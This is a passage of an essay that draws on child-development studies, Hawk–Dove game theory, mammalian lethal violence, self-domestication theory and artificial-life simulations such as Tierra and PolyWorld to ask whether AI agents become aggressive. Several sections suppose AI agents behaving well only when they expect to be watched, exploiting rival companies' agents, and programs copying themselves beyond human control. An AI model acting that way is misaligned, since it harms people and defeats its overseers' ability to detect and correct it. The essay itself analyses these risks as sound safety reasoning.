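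Evidence from humans covers only half of the comparison between social drives and upbringing. The Romanian orphans presumably had normal social drives, and their appalling upbringing harmed them badly. Nobody can raise a child who lacks social drives to find out what a good upbringing would do. The nearest case may be people with psychopathic traits, some of whom Byrnes thinks may lack approval reward, but they differ from other people in many other ways, including their upbringings.

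## Do children pass through an aggressive or selfish phase?

Toddlers hit, bite and grab more than older children do, and most of them grow out of it. People who compare AI training to childhood sometimes expect an agent to become aggressive while it is immature and settle down later. The phase in children supports that expectation only if its causes also operate in AI agents, so it matters what starts and ends the phase, as well as how many children have one.

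### How physical aggression changes with age

*Risk Factors Associated With Boys’ and Girls’ Developmental Trajectories of Physical Aggression* (Teymoori, Côté and colleagues, 2018) followed 2,223 children born in Quebec in 1997 and 1998. Mothers rated how often their child got into fights, physically attacked others, and hit, bit or kicked other children. Teachers answered the same questions from when the children were 6, and the children did so from age 10. The table gives some of the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 6.

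| Age | Mothers | Teachers | Children themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.69 | | |
| 2.5 | 0.99 | | |
| 3.5 | 1.37 | | |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.57 | |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.54 | |
| 10 | | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| 13 | | 0.18 | 0.63 |

The mothers' ratings of aggression doubled between ages 1.5 and 3.5, then fell by about a third by age 8, when they were still higher than at 1.5. Part of the apparent decline after age 8 comes from a change of rater, because teachers gave much lower scores than mothers did at age 6. Teachers' ratings fell a long way between ages 6 and 13, but the children's ratings of themselves hardly changed between 10 and 13.

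Some of the disagreement between raters may reflect real differences in behavior, because a child can fight with a brother at home and behave well in class. The later figures are also less reliable. Teachers rated only 35% of the original children at age 13, and the families who dropped out tended to be poorer, which matters because low income is one of the better predictors of persistent aggression.

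Mothers' ratings do seem to reflect what children do. In *The observation of early aggression*, Mesman, Alink and colleagues watched children in a laboratory and found that the children's aggression was related to their mothers' ratings at ages 2 to 4. *Known Risk Factors for Violence Predict 12-Month-Old Infants’ Aggressiveness With Peers* reports a similar correlation for 271 British infants observed at simulated birthday parties.

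But direct observation may put the peak earlier. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* (Hay, Paine and colleagues, 2021) also used birthday parties, and found that 20% of one-year-olds used bodily force against another child. They mostly pushed or pulled, and only 6% hit or tried to bite. Between the visits at 1 and 2.5 years, the average score for bodily force fell from 0.93 to 0.27 in girls and from 1.34 to 0.17 in boys. The Quebec mothers reported an increase over much of the same period. Both results could be right, because a child has fewer chances to fight at a party in a laboratory than during months at home with a sibling.

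### What the average hides

The average would rise and fall even if only one child in five went through a violent phase and the others never changed. To find out how many children follow the average, researchers use statistical models that sort them into groups with similar curves, called trajectories.

Teymoori and colleagues did this for the 1,511 children with enough ratings. About 22% of the girls had what looks like a true phase, with high ratings from their mothers up to age 4 and low ratings from everyone from age 5. Another 53% were low throughout, and the remaining 25% had the highest ratings of the three groups from toddlerhood to age 13. (Girls' scores varied so little that the researchers had to reduce them to "aggressive" or "not aggressive", so the last group need not be very violent.)

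The researchers sorted the boys into five groups, and more than half were in the two that stayed at very low or fairly low levels throughout. Another 6%, the chronic group, had the highest ratings from teachers and from themselves between the ages of 6 and 13, and their mothers' ratings tended to increase with age. This group depends partly on how the researchers built their model. The usual statistical criterion slightly favoured four groups, which would not have separated these boys from the rest, and the group shrank to 3% when the researchers included boys with fewer ratings.

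More frequent measurements give a more detailed picture. Nærde, Janson and Stoolmiller (2024), in *Modeling trajectories of physical aggression from infancy to pre-school age*, collected an average of 12 parental reports per child on 1,141 Norwegian children between ages 1 and 5, and found nine trajectories. In two of them, covering 38% of the children, aggression started low, peaked and returned to a low level. Another 12% started high but were low by age 5. So about half of the children had something like a phase that ended before they started school. Of the rest, 14% were never very aggressive, 33% were still somewhat aggressive at age 5, and 3% reached a very high peak at about age 2 and stayed high.

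A study that began in infancy found even less sign of a general phase. Van Adrichem, Huijbregts and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Inhibitory Control, Attention and Vocabulary in Physical Aggression Trajectories*, asked Dutch mothers to rate physical aggression in 182 children at 12, 20 and 30 months. The average rating did not rise. About 66% of the children they could classify stayed low throughout, 19% started low and rose, 12% started at a moderate level and fell, and 3% (six boys) stayed high.

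These results are more compatible with the Quebec study than they seem. The Dutch study stopped at 30 months, a year before the peak in Quebec, so some of the quiet children may have become aggressive later. The Dutch children were also all first-born, so many had no sibling close in age to fight with at home. In Norway, having such a sibling was the best single predictor of a child's trajectory.

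An aggressive phase is common in early childhood but far from universal, and a small minority of children do not grow out of it. Averages could hide similar differences between AI agents. Average aggression across ten training runs might rise and then fall smoothly, even if eight of the agents never became aggressive and one never stopped.

### Whether children learn to be aggressive or learn to stop

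The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that children learn aggression by watching other people and by finding out that it works. In his best-known experiments, in the early 1960s, young children who had seen an adult beat an inflatable doll were more likely to beat it themselves. If children learned aggression only in these ways, we might expect it to increase as they see more of it and practice it more. About 20 years before the Quebec study, reports by the US Surgeon General and the World Health Organization did conclude that most violent adolescents had first become violent in adolescence.

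Richard Tremblay, one of the researchers on the Quebec study, thinks nearly the opposite, that physical aggression appears early without anyone teaching it and children have to learn not to use it. Infants start to hit, bite and pull before their first birthday, as soon as they have the motor skills. According to Nærde and colleagues, trajectory studies also usually find no group of children whose physical aggression begins in middle childhood or later.

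The early start of aggression is good evidence against the idea that children pick up violence from school friends or television, but it doesn't prove that aggression is unlearned. A one-year-old has already had many chances to learn that pulling on a toy often gets them the toy. The effect of siblings is also ambiguous. Gerald Patterson, a psychologist who studied aggression in families, suggested that siblings train each other by practising coercion, copying it and being rewarded for it, but a sibling might just be a convenient target.

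Genetic evidence also leaves open whether toddlers learn to hit. *Genetic and contextual risks and developmental mechanisms underlying childhood aggression* (Ostner, Tein and colleagues, 2026) cites twin studies that attribute at least half of the individual differences in aggression to genes. But these studies explain only why some children hit more than others. Every toddler could still learn to hit from experience, with genes affecting only how quickly they learn or how easily they get angry.

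Tremblay's view seems the better account of how physical aggression begins, since aggression appears so early and in so many children. But his view still allows learning to have a large effect afterwards, because children have a reason to keep hitting if it gets them what they want and to stop if they meet firm resistance.

### What brings aggression down

Many psychologists explain the decline in aggression by the growth of language and self-control. Children who can ask for a toy or wait for it have less need to grab or hit. On this account, toddlers are aggressive because they can use force before they can restrain themselves. This explanation is the most interesting one for AI because it predicts an aggressive phase in any learner whose capabilities develop before its restraint, even one without an instinct for violence.

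The evidence for the part about language is weak. In *Physical Aggression and Language Ability from 17 to 72 Months* (2014), Girard, Pingault and colleagues studied 2,057 children from the Quebec cohort. Children with poorer language were slightly more aggressive, but the correlations never exceeded 0.1 in size. When the researchers adjusted for parenting, non-verbal intelligence and sex, the few remaining links over time were just as small, and in these better language went with more aggression. With or without these adjustments, they found no links over time after age 41 months.

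Self-control is slightly more closely linked to aggression. Van Adrichem and colleagues had mothers tell their 12-month-olds not to touch an attractive toy. When the children were 30 months old, an experimenter put a gift in front of each child, asked the child to wait and left the room for three minutes. Children who waited better tended to be less aggressive at that age, but the correlation was only −0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in aggression.

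The children whose aggression started at a moderate level and then fell fit the explanation quite well. At 12 months, they looked at the toy without touching it 18% of the time, compared with 38% for children who were never very aggressive. By 30 months, their aggression had fallen to typical levels and they did about as well as the others on the test of self-control. But this group had only 21 children, and scores on the two self-control tests were only weakly correlated (0.12), so the tests may not measure the same ability. Growing self-control plausibly reduces aggression, but these studies don't show that it is the main cause of the decline.

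Parenting also seems to affect aggression. In Girard and colleagues' study, punitive parenting was associated with more aggression at every age, and in Norway, harsh parenting by either parent when a child was 1 predicted which trajectory the child would follow. These correlations are hard to interpret because difficult children provoke harsh responses and parents pass on genes as well as habits.

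Ostner and colleagues describe a randomised trial that avoids this problem. In it, 731 low-income families with high-risk two-year-olds either received a parenting programme called the Family Check-Up or did not. Researchers offered the programme nearly every year until the children were 10. Earlier analyses of the trial found that the programme improved children's self-control and slowed the growth of antisocial behaviour between ages 2 and 14. Better parenting can therefore change the course of aggression in families at risk. The trial can't show what would happen to children nobody corrected, since parents in both groups presumably told their children not to hit.

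### Force without anger

The self-control explanation assumes toddlers hit because they are frustrated and can't stop themselves. The psychologist Audun Dahl tested this assumption in *Infants’ Unprovoked Acts of Force Toward Others* (2015). He avoids calling infants aggressive because the word suggests an intention to harm, which is difficult or impossible to establish at that age.

*Most acts of aggression by toddlers are unprovoked* (Jarrett, 2015) describes the two parts of Dahl's study. Dahl first asked 74 mothers of infants between 11 and 24 months to describe a recent time when their child had harmed someone. In 76% of the cases, the child was unprovoked and showed no visible distress. He then filmed 26 other infants at home for two and a half hours at a time, at 14, 19 and 24 months. In the films, 49% of the acts of force were unprovoked, 43% were provoked and 8% were accidental.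 The unprovoked share may be lower in the films because mothers overlook some provocations or remember unprovoked attacks better.

Most of the unprovoked acts looked like exploration or attempts to get attention. Others were clumsy, as when a child hit the dog, probably while trying to stroke it. Infants who showed more pleasure in general also used more unprovoked force. One mother told Dahl that her 18-month-old daughter would get excited while playing with her parents and suddenly give them "a big whack in our face".

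Provoked force kept increasing up to 24 months, while unprovoked force peaked at around 18 months and then declined, modestly at first. Dahl's thesis on the same families, *Mothers' orientations to infants' moral, prudential, and pragmatic transgressions* (2014), reports 0.85 unprovoked acts per hour at 14 months, 1.42 at 19 months and 1.27 at 24 months. So the single aggressive phase that appears in mothers' ratings may be at least two overlapping phases with different causes. Better self-control would help with hitting out of anger, but a child who hits to see what happens needs to learn that hitting hurts others.

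Dahl's thesis cites earlier work in which mothers responded to 85% of their infants' harmful acts, compared with 62% of acts that endangered the infant and 46% of acts that caused inconvenience, such as spilling food. During Dahl's own home visits, mothers responded more firmly to harm, with more direct commands and physical intervention and less distraction or compromise. These reactions could teach infants that hurting people is a special kind of wrong, but Dahl's observations don't show how much each reaction changed what the child did next.

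### Helping and sharing

Children start to help others more often during their second year, when they also start to use force more often, as Dahl and Martinez note in their review of the research, *Theoretical Implications of a Joint Look at Early Prosocial and Aggressive Tendencies*. For example, the developmental psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that infants of this age will hand an adult an object the adult can't reach. This suggests that toddlers are not generally selfish, since we would then expect them to help rarely while they were hitting often.

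Hay, Paine and colleagues observed one-year-olds at birthday parties. Half offered a toy to another child, and 43% tugged on another child's toy. Infants who did more of one tended to do more of the other, and to use more bodily force. The correlations were small (between 0.15 and 0.26), but all were positive. The researchers interpret them as signs of a general tendency to engage with other children, which is stronger in some infants than in others.

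Dahl and Martinez conclude that neither helping nor hitting is guided at first by concern for other people's welfare. Infants enjoy company, and they can get a response by handing someone a spoon or by hitting them on the nose. About a year later, children often comfort someone who is upset, and they want a person in need to get help even if somebody else provides it. By around their third birthday, they judge that hitting is wrong and explain why by referring to the victim's welfare. Helping and hitting start to look like opposites only as this concern develops.

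An experiment that seemed to show an earlier moral sense, in infants, did not replicate. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a puppet struggling up a hill, one character that pushed it up and another that pushed it down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the helper. The ManyBabies project repeated the experiment with 567 infants in 37 laboratories and reported in 2024 that about 49% chose the helper, about what chance would produce. The hill experiment is no longer good evidence that infants prefer helpers, though they may still do so in other situations or at later ages.

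Sharing seems to develop later than helping, perhaps because the child has to give up more. In *Egalitarianism in Young Children*, Fehr, Bernhard and Rockenbach (2008) let Swiss children aged 3 to 8 divide sweets between themselves and another child. In one game, a child could either split two sweets evenly or keep both. Fewer than one in ten children aged 3 to 4 shared. Almost half of those aged 7 to 8 shared with a child from their own playschool, kindergarten or school class, and fewer shared with a child from elsewhere.

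This experiment shows that children become less selfish with sweets as they grow up, but not that they go through a selfish phase, because nothing in it suggests that three-year-olds had become more selfish than they were at two. Children may instead start out making selfish choices. The older children's favouritism also matters for the comparison with AI, because an agent could likewise become more generous to its own group without becoming more generous to people.

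### Which causes carry over to AI agents

Nobody has to teach babies to want attention or to get angry when someone takes their toy. If Byrnes is right about social drives, babies are also born with a tendency to care about other people's feelings and about what others think of them. An AI agent that learns only from reward has whatever drives its reward function supplies. If those include nothing like anger or concern for others, the agent lacks one cause of toddlers' provoked aggression, but it also lacks something that seems to help children stop.

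The random shots that the Gathering agents fired early in training are a closer counterpart to toddlers' exploratory force. But toddlers usually discover that force upsets people, whereas the agents discovered that shooting increased their reward when apples were scarce. An agent's exploratory aggression should fade only if its environment makes aggression unrewarding or its reward function penalises the harm.

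The idea that capability can develop before restraint applies quite well to language models. A model learns in pretraining how people threaten and deceive each other, and developers mostly train it not to do so afterwards. But developers chose this order and could change it, for example by mixing the two kinds of training. Another difference is that a toddler's self-control improves partly because the brain matures, as it does in almost every child, while a neural network changes only through training. An agent whose training never rewards restraint may therefore start out aggressive and stay that way.

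Children also hit most often when they are too small to do much damage. Adolescents who become violent are more dangerous, partly because they may use weapons. Nothing ensures that AI agents will likewise be most aggressive while they are weak. If developers train an agent to behave well and then extend its abilities, it may gain ways of doing harm that its earlier training didn't cover. It could then enter a new aggressive phase when it is already powerful.

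Correction by others is the easiest cause to reproduce, since developers can penalise an agent for every harmful act they detect. They might be more consistent than mothers who respond to 85% of their children's harmful acts. But such penalties would teach the household robot from the earlier example only to avoid dragging the child when it expected someone to notice. By about age 3, children can explain that hitting is wrong because it hurts. We can't tell from these studies whether correction produces this concern for others or only guides a concern that would have developed anyway, because ordinary children have both human drives and parents who correct them.

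A child keeps developing whether or not anyone plans it, but an AI agent's training stops when its developers decide, and many models do not keep learning after release. If developers released a checkpoint from the middle of an aggressive phase and never trained it further, the aggression would in effect become a lasting trait.

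## When does natural selection favour aggression?

Toddlers start hitting before anyone teaches them to, which suggests that natural selection gave people some of their capacity for violence. But selection has also produced a lot of restraint. Rival stags, for example, push against each other with antlers whose shape helps prevent serious injury, and the weaker one usually gives up. Before asking whether evolving AI agents would become aggressive, we need to know which conditions lead to fighting and which to restraint.

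The London Review of Books' *Evolution and Theory of Games* explains that restraint in fights became a paradox once biologists accepted that selection favours individuals who look after themselves. If winning brings an advantage, an animal should fight to win, regardless of the rules or how weak its rival is.

### The Hawk–Dove game

John Maynard Smith and George Price offered a solution in 1973 by treating animal contests as a game in which an animal's best behaviour depends on what the others do.

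In the simplest version, two animals of the same species compete for something, such as a piece of food, that would increase the winner's expected number of offspring by V. A "hawk" attacks and keeps fighting until it wins or is injured, and an injury reduces its expected number of offspring by C. A "dove" makes threats but retreats if its rival attacks.

Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory* gives the payoffs. Two hawks each have an even chance of winning the prize or getting hurt, so each can expect (V − C)/2. A hawk takes the whole prize from a dove, which gets nothing but is unharmed. Two doves get V/2 each on average. If the prize is worth 4 and an injury costs 10, the payoffs are:

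| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

Let p be the share of hawks in the population. If animals meet at random, a hawk's average payoff is −3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 7p, and a dove's is 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p. When only 10% of the animals are hawks, hawks get 3.3 and doves get 1.8, so hawks spread. When 70% are hawks, they get −0.9 and doves get 0.6, so hawks decline. The two types do equally well when 4 − 7p = 2 − 2p, which gives p = 0.4. At that point both get 1.2, and the population stays at 40% hawks.

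In general, the stable share of hawks is V/C, where V is the value of the prize and C is the harm from an injury, as long as V is smaller than C. If V is larger, no mixture is stable. Suppose the prize is still worth 4, but an injury takes away only 3. Two hawks get 0.5 each, which is better than the zero a dove gets against a hawk. Hawks do better against both types, so they take over. Each hawk gets 0.5, although everyone would get 2 in a population of doves. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like most of the social dilemmas in Gathering.

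More dangerous weapons can make a population safer. With 40% hawks, 16% of meetings lead to a fight, and the two animals together lose an average of 1.6 per meeting to injuries. If an injured animal lost 40 instead of 10, only 10% of the animals would be hawks, 1% of meetings would lead to a fight, and the average combined loss would fall to 0.4.

The 40% could also mean either that four animals in ten always attack while the rest never do, or that every animal attacks in four contests out of ten. The payoffs are the same, but some animals have a more aggressive disposition than others only in the first case. The game therefore predicts how much aggression a population will have, but not how it is divided among the animals.

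Maynard Smith and Price also considered retaliators, which behave like doves unless their rival attacks, and then fight back. With the payoffs in the table, retaliators get 2 from each other, and a lone hawk among them gets −3. Even if an injury subtracted only 3, the hawk would get 0.5 and fail to spread. But without hawks, doves do just as well as retaliators, so over a long period they can replace retaliators by chance. Hawks could then invade once retaliators fell below about 29% of the population, or below 57% if an injury subtracted only 3. The less harmful injuries are, the sooner a decline in retaliators lets hawks invade.

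In all these calculations, the animals meet as strangers and no others watch. *Eavesdropping and animal conflict* (Johnstone, 2001) adds bystanders that see a fight and adjust how they treat the contestants afterwards. If bystanders give way to an animal they have seen win, winning brings more than the prize itself. This gives animals an extra reason to fight, although we might expect an audience to discourage fighting by giving aggressive animals a bad reputation.

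### Lethal violence across mammals

Researchers can't easily measure what a prize or an injury is worth to a wild animal, but they can count deaths. *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence* (Gómez, Verdú and colleagues, 2016) compiled causes of death for 1,024 mammal species and more than 600 human populations. In almost 40% of the mammal species, at least some recorded deaths were killings by members of the same species, including infanticide and cannibalism. Such killings made up only about 0.3% of recorded deaths on average across all the mammal species. Meerkats had the highest percentage, at over 19%, according to a chart on the blog Why Evolution Is True.

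Lethal violence was more common in social species than in solitary ones, and in territorial species than in non-territorial ones. The result for territory fits the Hawk–Dove game, since a territory is a valuable prize that only one owner or group can hold. Social animals may kill each other more often partly because they meet more often.

Gómez and colleagues then estimated how much lethal violence to expect in humans, given their place in the mammalian family tree. The method works because related species tend to have similar levels of violence. Statisticians measure this similarity with λ, which is 0 if relatives are no more alike than unrelated species, and 1 if they are as alike as we would expect from a trait that drifted gradually along the branches of the tree. For lethal violence, λ was above 0.6 but clearly below 1. They estimated that about 2% of human deaths would be killings by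 other humans, nearly seven times the mammalian average. Their estimate for the ancestor of all apes was similar, at 1.8%.

This doesn't show that humans have genes that make them kill 2% of each other. Related species often share ways of life as well as genes, and Gómez and colleagues think the inherited effect involves more than a genetic inclination. Related species can also have very different levels of lethal violence, as chimpanzees and bonobos do, even though both are equally closely related to us.

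More fundamentally, the measure combines very different acts. Infanticide by males and killings in raids on neighbouring groups count towards the same percentage. The 2% is therefore weak evidence about war, and it doesn't distinguish reactive from proactive aggression. It also excludes attacks that the victim survived.

Social arrangements seem to strongly affect how often people kill each other. Killings were more common than predicted in chiefdoms and less common in states, perhaps because states punish people who use force without permission. Gómez told Pacific Standard that evolutionary history does not completely constrain people.

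### How violent foragers were

Researchers disagree about how often people killed each other before there were farms and states. Gómez and colleagues found that killings in prehistoric bands and tribes were close to the predicted 2% of deaths. But *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) cites archaeological and ethnographic evidence that war alone caused more than 10% of deaths.

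Gómez and colleagues think their figure is lower than some earlier ones because they included more populations and gave larger samples more weight. Weighting can change the average a lot. Suppose archaeologists find 10 skeletons at one site, three of them with fatal wounds, and 490 at another, five of them with fatal wounds. The average is about 15.5% if both sites count equally, but 1.6% if every skeleton counts equally. Counting every skeleton equally makes the average less sensitive to a small site with unusually many violent deaths, but more dependent on a few large cemeteries.

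Skeletons are also imperfect evidence, because many fatal injuries leave no mark on bone. Gómez and colleagues found no sign that skeletons led them to underestimate lethal violence in the periods they could check against written statistics, but prehistory has no written statistics.

Living foragers have a higher rate of violent death than the 2% estimate. This may be because researchers have better records of their deaths, or because these groups now live closer together or have been in contact with violent colonial societies. If contact is the reason, living foragers are a poor guide to our ancestors. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson asks in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why are humans so kind, yet so cruel?* whether war is an ancient human drive or developed later as societies changed. Evidence of killing can't settle this by itself, because a person found with an arrowhead in their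 ribs might have died in a war or in a quarrel.

### Generosity at home and hostility abroad

The dispute about foragers matters because war might help to explain human kindness. Choi and Bowles define altruism as helping members of your group even though it leaves you worse off, and parochialism as hostility towards outsiders. Each trait seems to put people at a disadvantage, because altruists make sacrifices for benefits that everyone in the group shares, and parochial people miss out on trade with other groups. Choi and Bowles used a computer simulation to test whether the two traits could evolve together.

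The simulation had 20 groups with 26 adults in each. Each person was either altruistic or not and either parochial or tolerant, and children inherited these traits. Each altruist gave up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which the group shared equally. The altruist's own share was less than 0.001, so altruism left the individual worse off. About a quarter of each generation moved to another group.

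In every generation, each group met another. Tolerant members gained from peaceful meetings. Hostility was more likely when there was a larger number of parochial people in either group, and it could lead to war. Only parochial altruists fought, since everyone else was friendly to outsiders or unwilling to risk their lives for the group.

Suppose parochial altruists make up 60% of one group and 30% of another, and their meeting turns hostile. The difference is 30 percentage points, so the chance of war is 30%. *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) puts the stronger group's chance of winning that war at 65%, and otherwise the war ends in a draw. Either way, about 14% of the fighters on both sides die. If the stronger group wins, 75% of the losing group's survivors die too, and the winners' children take their places.

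All the simulated people were tolerant and selfish at first. Over many thousands of generations, the population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4% of people were parochial altruists and 24% of meetings were hostile. In the warlike state, about two-thirds were parochial altruists, three-quarters of meetings were hostile, and war killed 3.6% of the population per generation. The change from peace to war could take fewer than 200 generations.

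Parochial altruists spread even though each of them would have had more children by becoming tolerant or selfish. They mostly fought groups with fewer fighters, so the children who replaced the losers came largely from groups with many parochial altruists. This didn't depend on close kinship, which is the usual reason Hamilton's rule favours altruism. Larger groups and more migration made parochial altruism rarer by reducing the differences between groups.

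Wrangham objects that human groups rarely died out completely and that people moved between them too often for this kind of selection to have had much effect. The simulation already includes a lot of migration, so the objection depends on whether real migration was higher, or real conquest rarer, than in the simulation. He also points out that chimpanzees die in fights between groups at similar rates to humans, yet have not become as docile. This is a good reason to doubt that war made people less reactively aggressive, but Choi and Bowles were trying to explain why people are generous to their own group and hostile to others.

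Choi and Bowles show in a simulation that selection can favour kindness and violence together. But there is no evidence that the genes in their simulation exist, and they note that teaching and experience can easily redirect or override human parochialism.

### Wrangham's self-domestication hypothesis

Wrangham thinks that humans domesticated themselves, through selection that made them less prone to reactive aggression but left their capacity for planned violence intact. He reports that fights within human groups are hundreds or thousands of times less frequent than among wild chimpanzees or bonobos. Human skulls from the last 300,000 years or so also have shorter faces and smaller teeth than those of earlier ancestors, as domesticated animals often do compared with their wild relatives.

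It is hard to explain how this happened. Among most primates that live in groups with several males and females, the strongest male becomes dominant by fighting and fathers more offspring than other males. Wrangham argues that among humans, someone had to physically stop such bullies. Women may have preferred gentler men, or hunters gentler partners, but a sufficiently strong bully could ignore these preferences and take food and mates by force.

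Wrangham thinks language made this possible. Weaker men could agree in secret to kill a bully, then attack when he could not fight back, at little risk to themselves. Over many generations, these killings would have removed men who lost their tempers and tried to dominate others, while sparing those who could plan a killing. Observers have recorded capital punishment among mobile hunter-gatherers on every continent where such societies lived, and bullies were common victims. Wrangham also told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that the two kinds of aggression use different connections between the same brain regions, so selection can change them independently. For example, breeders can produce rats with more proactive and less reactive aggression.

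Nobody knows how many executions would have been enough to make bullies rarer. If bullies had 25% more children than other men and their sons were always bullies too, the formula for discarding selfish AI agents implies that executions would have to prevent more than 20% of bullies from having children. The true figure could differ a lot, since sons do not simply copy their fathers and an executed man may already have children. Wrangham agrees that quantitative tests would be useful, but records of capital punishment among hunter-gatherers are limited.

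The anatomical evidence is open to several objections. The doubts about a general domestication syndrome apply to humans too, and Wrangham admits that the human changes could be separate adaptations unrelated to aggression. According to *Human Social Evolution*, even foxes bred for fearful aggression developed some of the supposed signs of domestication, such as white spots. If breeding for aggression can produce these signs, their presence in humans is weaker evidence of selection against it. Some researchers have also taken the whites of human eyes as a sign of domestication, but *Look past the cooperative eye hypothesis* points out that domesticated llamas and yaks can have strongly pigmented eyes.

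McCall (2025), in *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition*, argues that the timing of language does not fit the change in human faces. Neanderthals may well have had language, but they kept their heavily built faces. Human faces also continued to become more lightly built over roughly the last 12,000 years, long after language appeared. He suggests population density as an explanation instead, because it strongly affects how much men compete for mates among modern hunter-gatherers. Wrangham had already considered population density and found no clear support for it, partly because wild monkeys and apes are not more tolerant where they live closer together.

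*Human Social Evolution* proposes instead that selection favoured emotional control rather than docility. Humans can suppress their anger or summon it, depending on the situation and the rules of their society. On this view, a person who seems gentle may be capable of rage but have learned when not to show it. If someone changed the rules to allow aggression, a docile AI agent should stay calm, whereas one with good emotional control might immediately become aggressive.

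Wrangham's explanation is plausible but far from established. Still, it helps show why punishment might not make a population harmless. If people punish only open, impulsive aggression, selection favours individuals who plan their violence, and the punishers need to be good at planned violence too.

### Whether AI agents face the same conditions

Natural selection is more likely to favour aggression when there is something to fight over, the contestants are strangers, they lose little by fighting, and nobody punishes aggression. These conditions can affect AI agents even without selection over generations, as scarce apples did in Gathering.

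Training does not usually make agents compete for resources. A language model that learns to answer questions is rewarded regardless of what other models do. Exceptions include games like Gathering and any training in which one agent gains when another loses. Competition is more common after release, since agents that trade shares or negotiate for opposing clients are dividing a limited amount of money. But much of what agents produce, such as translations or code, can be copied without taking it from anyone.

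An AI agent may risk much less by fighting than an animal does. A stag with a broken leg will probably die, but people can restore a damaged program from a backup, and an agent that loses a fight in training often starts again. If losing a fight does less harm than winning does good, the Hawk–Dove game predicts that hawks will take over. The prediction changes if developers respond to one agent's attack by withdrawing every copy of it, because the harm then extends beyond the agent that fought. The risk of withdrawal would shape agents' behaviour only if it influenced which agents developers kept or what they rewarded.

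How well punishment works depends on how often people notice an attack and can tell who was responsible. Punishing the household robot, for example, worked only if the parents saw about one incident in five. Developers may well manage that during training, when they can record everything an agent does. Catching attacks is harder after release, when the victim may belong to another company. Punishing only obvious aggression could also fail to reduce carefully planned aggression, as in Wrangham's account of early humans.

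Agents will often deal with strangers. A shopping agent may meet thousands of sellers' agents once each, and an agent with a bad reputation could return under a new name. Permanent identities and shared records would make retaliation and reputation possible, although Johnstone's work on bystanders suggests that a reputation for winning can also encourage fighting.

Companies that each run many agents could resemble the groups in Choi and Bowles's simulation. One company's agents might cooperate with each other and exploit its rivals' agents. If the losing company's customers then switched to the winner, copies of the winner's agents would replace the loser's, much as the children of the victors replaced a defeated group. This would happen only if customers rewarded success against outsiders, and they might instead prefer agents that deal fairly with everyone. But a test in which a company's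 agents work only with each other would not show how they treat anyone else.

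## What happens to artificial agents that compete in simulated worlds?

Researchers write the rules of a simulated world, so they can change one rule at a time and see whether the agents still attack or cheat each other. Some agents evolve over generations and some learn from the points they score, so they can develop new tendencies during the experiment. Others are language models that were trained beforehand and usually learn nothing lasting in the simulation, so their behaviour reflects their earlier training and the situation researchers describe to them.

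### Parasites in Tierra

Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, wanted programs to evolve without anyone choosing what they evolved towards. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, the simulated computer he built for this. He started it with a single program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. Its descendants took turns using the processor and shared a memory that held 60,000 instructions, enough for 750 copies of the original. Copies sometimes contained errors, and the system deleted programs to make room for new ones. Ray did not score the programs, but those that were better at copying themselves became more common.

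A program could write only to its own part of the memory, but it could run a neighbour's instructions. It found the next piece of code it needed by searching nearby memory for a matching pattern, and the nearest match might be in another program. Parasites soon evolved that had lost their own copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead. They were much shorter than the original program, so they took less time to copy, but they could not reproduce alone.

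The programs "kept coming up with ways to exploit each other," Ray told the university's Messenger. Programs called hyper-parasites then evolved to exploit the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying instructions, the hyper-parasite took over the parasite's processor time and used it to copy itself. According to an account in the archive of the Ars Electronica festival, this drove the parasites extinct. The remaining hyper-parasites were closely related, and they evolved to cooperate so fully that they could reproduce only in groups. Cheaters then evolved that got between cooperating programs and briefly took control, so that the group copied the cheaters.

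Tierra's parasites are selfish in the evolutionary sense. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg write that parasites appear to be inevitable in evolving systems of replicators and emerge readily in both models and laboratory experiments. This supports the concern of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry about programs that copy themselves without human control. Tierra is much weaker evidence about domestication, because Ray deliberately avoided choosing which programs reproduced.

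Ray used a simulated computer partly because programs that evolved in real machine code might escape and become viruses, which would be hard to eradicate as they kept changing. He also thought real machine code might not support much evolution, because almost any random change breaks a program. This obstacle would be smaller for an AI system that changes its own code on purpose and tests the result, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

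### Cannibals in PolyWorld

PolyWorld, which Larry Yaeger built at Apple in the early 1990s, had more animal-like inhabitants. Their actions included moving, attacking, eating and mating (Budarham 1998, *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior*). Each agent had a neural network that chose among these actions. Genes determined how the network was wired. The network could also learn during the agent's life (Yaeger 1993, *POLYWORLD*). Yaeger did not score the agents either. They died if they ran out of energy, and passed on their genes if they mated.

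In his notes to *Polyworld Movies*, Yaeger describes his first successful population, which lived in a simple world with plenty of food. Its members always ran straight ahead and always tried to eat and mate, which was enough to survive. For a while, his only other populations were what he called indolent cannibals. He explained at Ars Electronica (1993) that these agents never went far from their parents or offspring, mated with their neighbours and lived by eating the young. Yaeger began to worry that he would never get anything else.

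Yaeger then realised that his own rules let parents gain energy by eating their newborns. Newborns started with plenty of energy, and their parents did not have to provide any of it. Suppose a newborn starts with 100 units of energy, and its parents use 30 to mate and then kill it. They gain 70 units overall by eating it. If they had to supply the 100 units themselves, they would lose 30 each time. Yaeger later made parents contribute energy to their offspring.

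The cannibals show that selection can find a violent strategy that the designer didn't want or foresee. But the strategy spread because attackers gained a lot from newborns and risked little harm in return. The Hawk–Dove game also favours attackers under these conditions. The runners evolved in the same way and had no need to attack anyone. Levy's *Artificial Life* (1992) also describes cannibalism in PolyWorld as the norm only in certain areas and at certain times. An AI developer could make a mistake like Yaeger's by giving every new copy of an agent a fresh budget and letting other agents take it.

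### Robots that mislead and robots that share

Researchers in Switzerland chose the parents in a series of experiments on evolved robots, which makes those experiments a better test of domestication than Tierra or PolyWorld, where nobody chose the parents.

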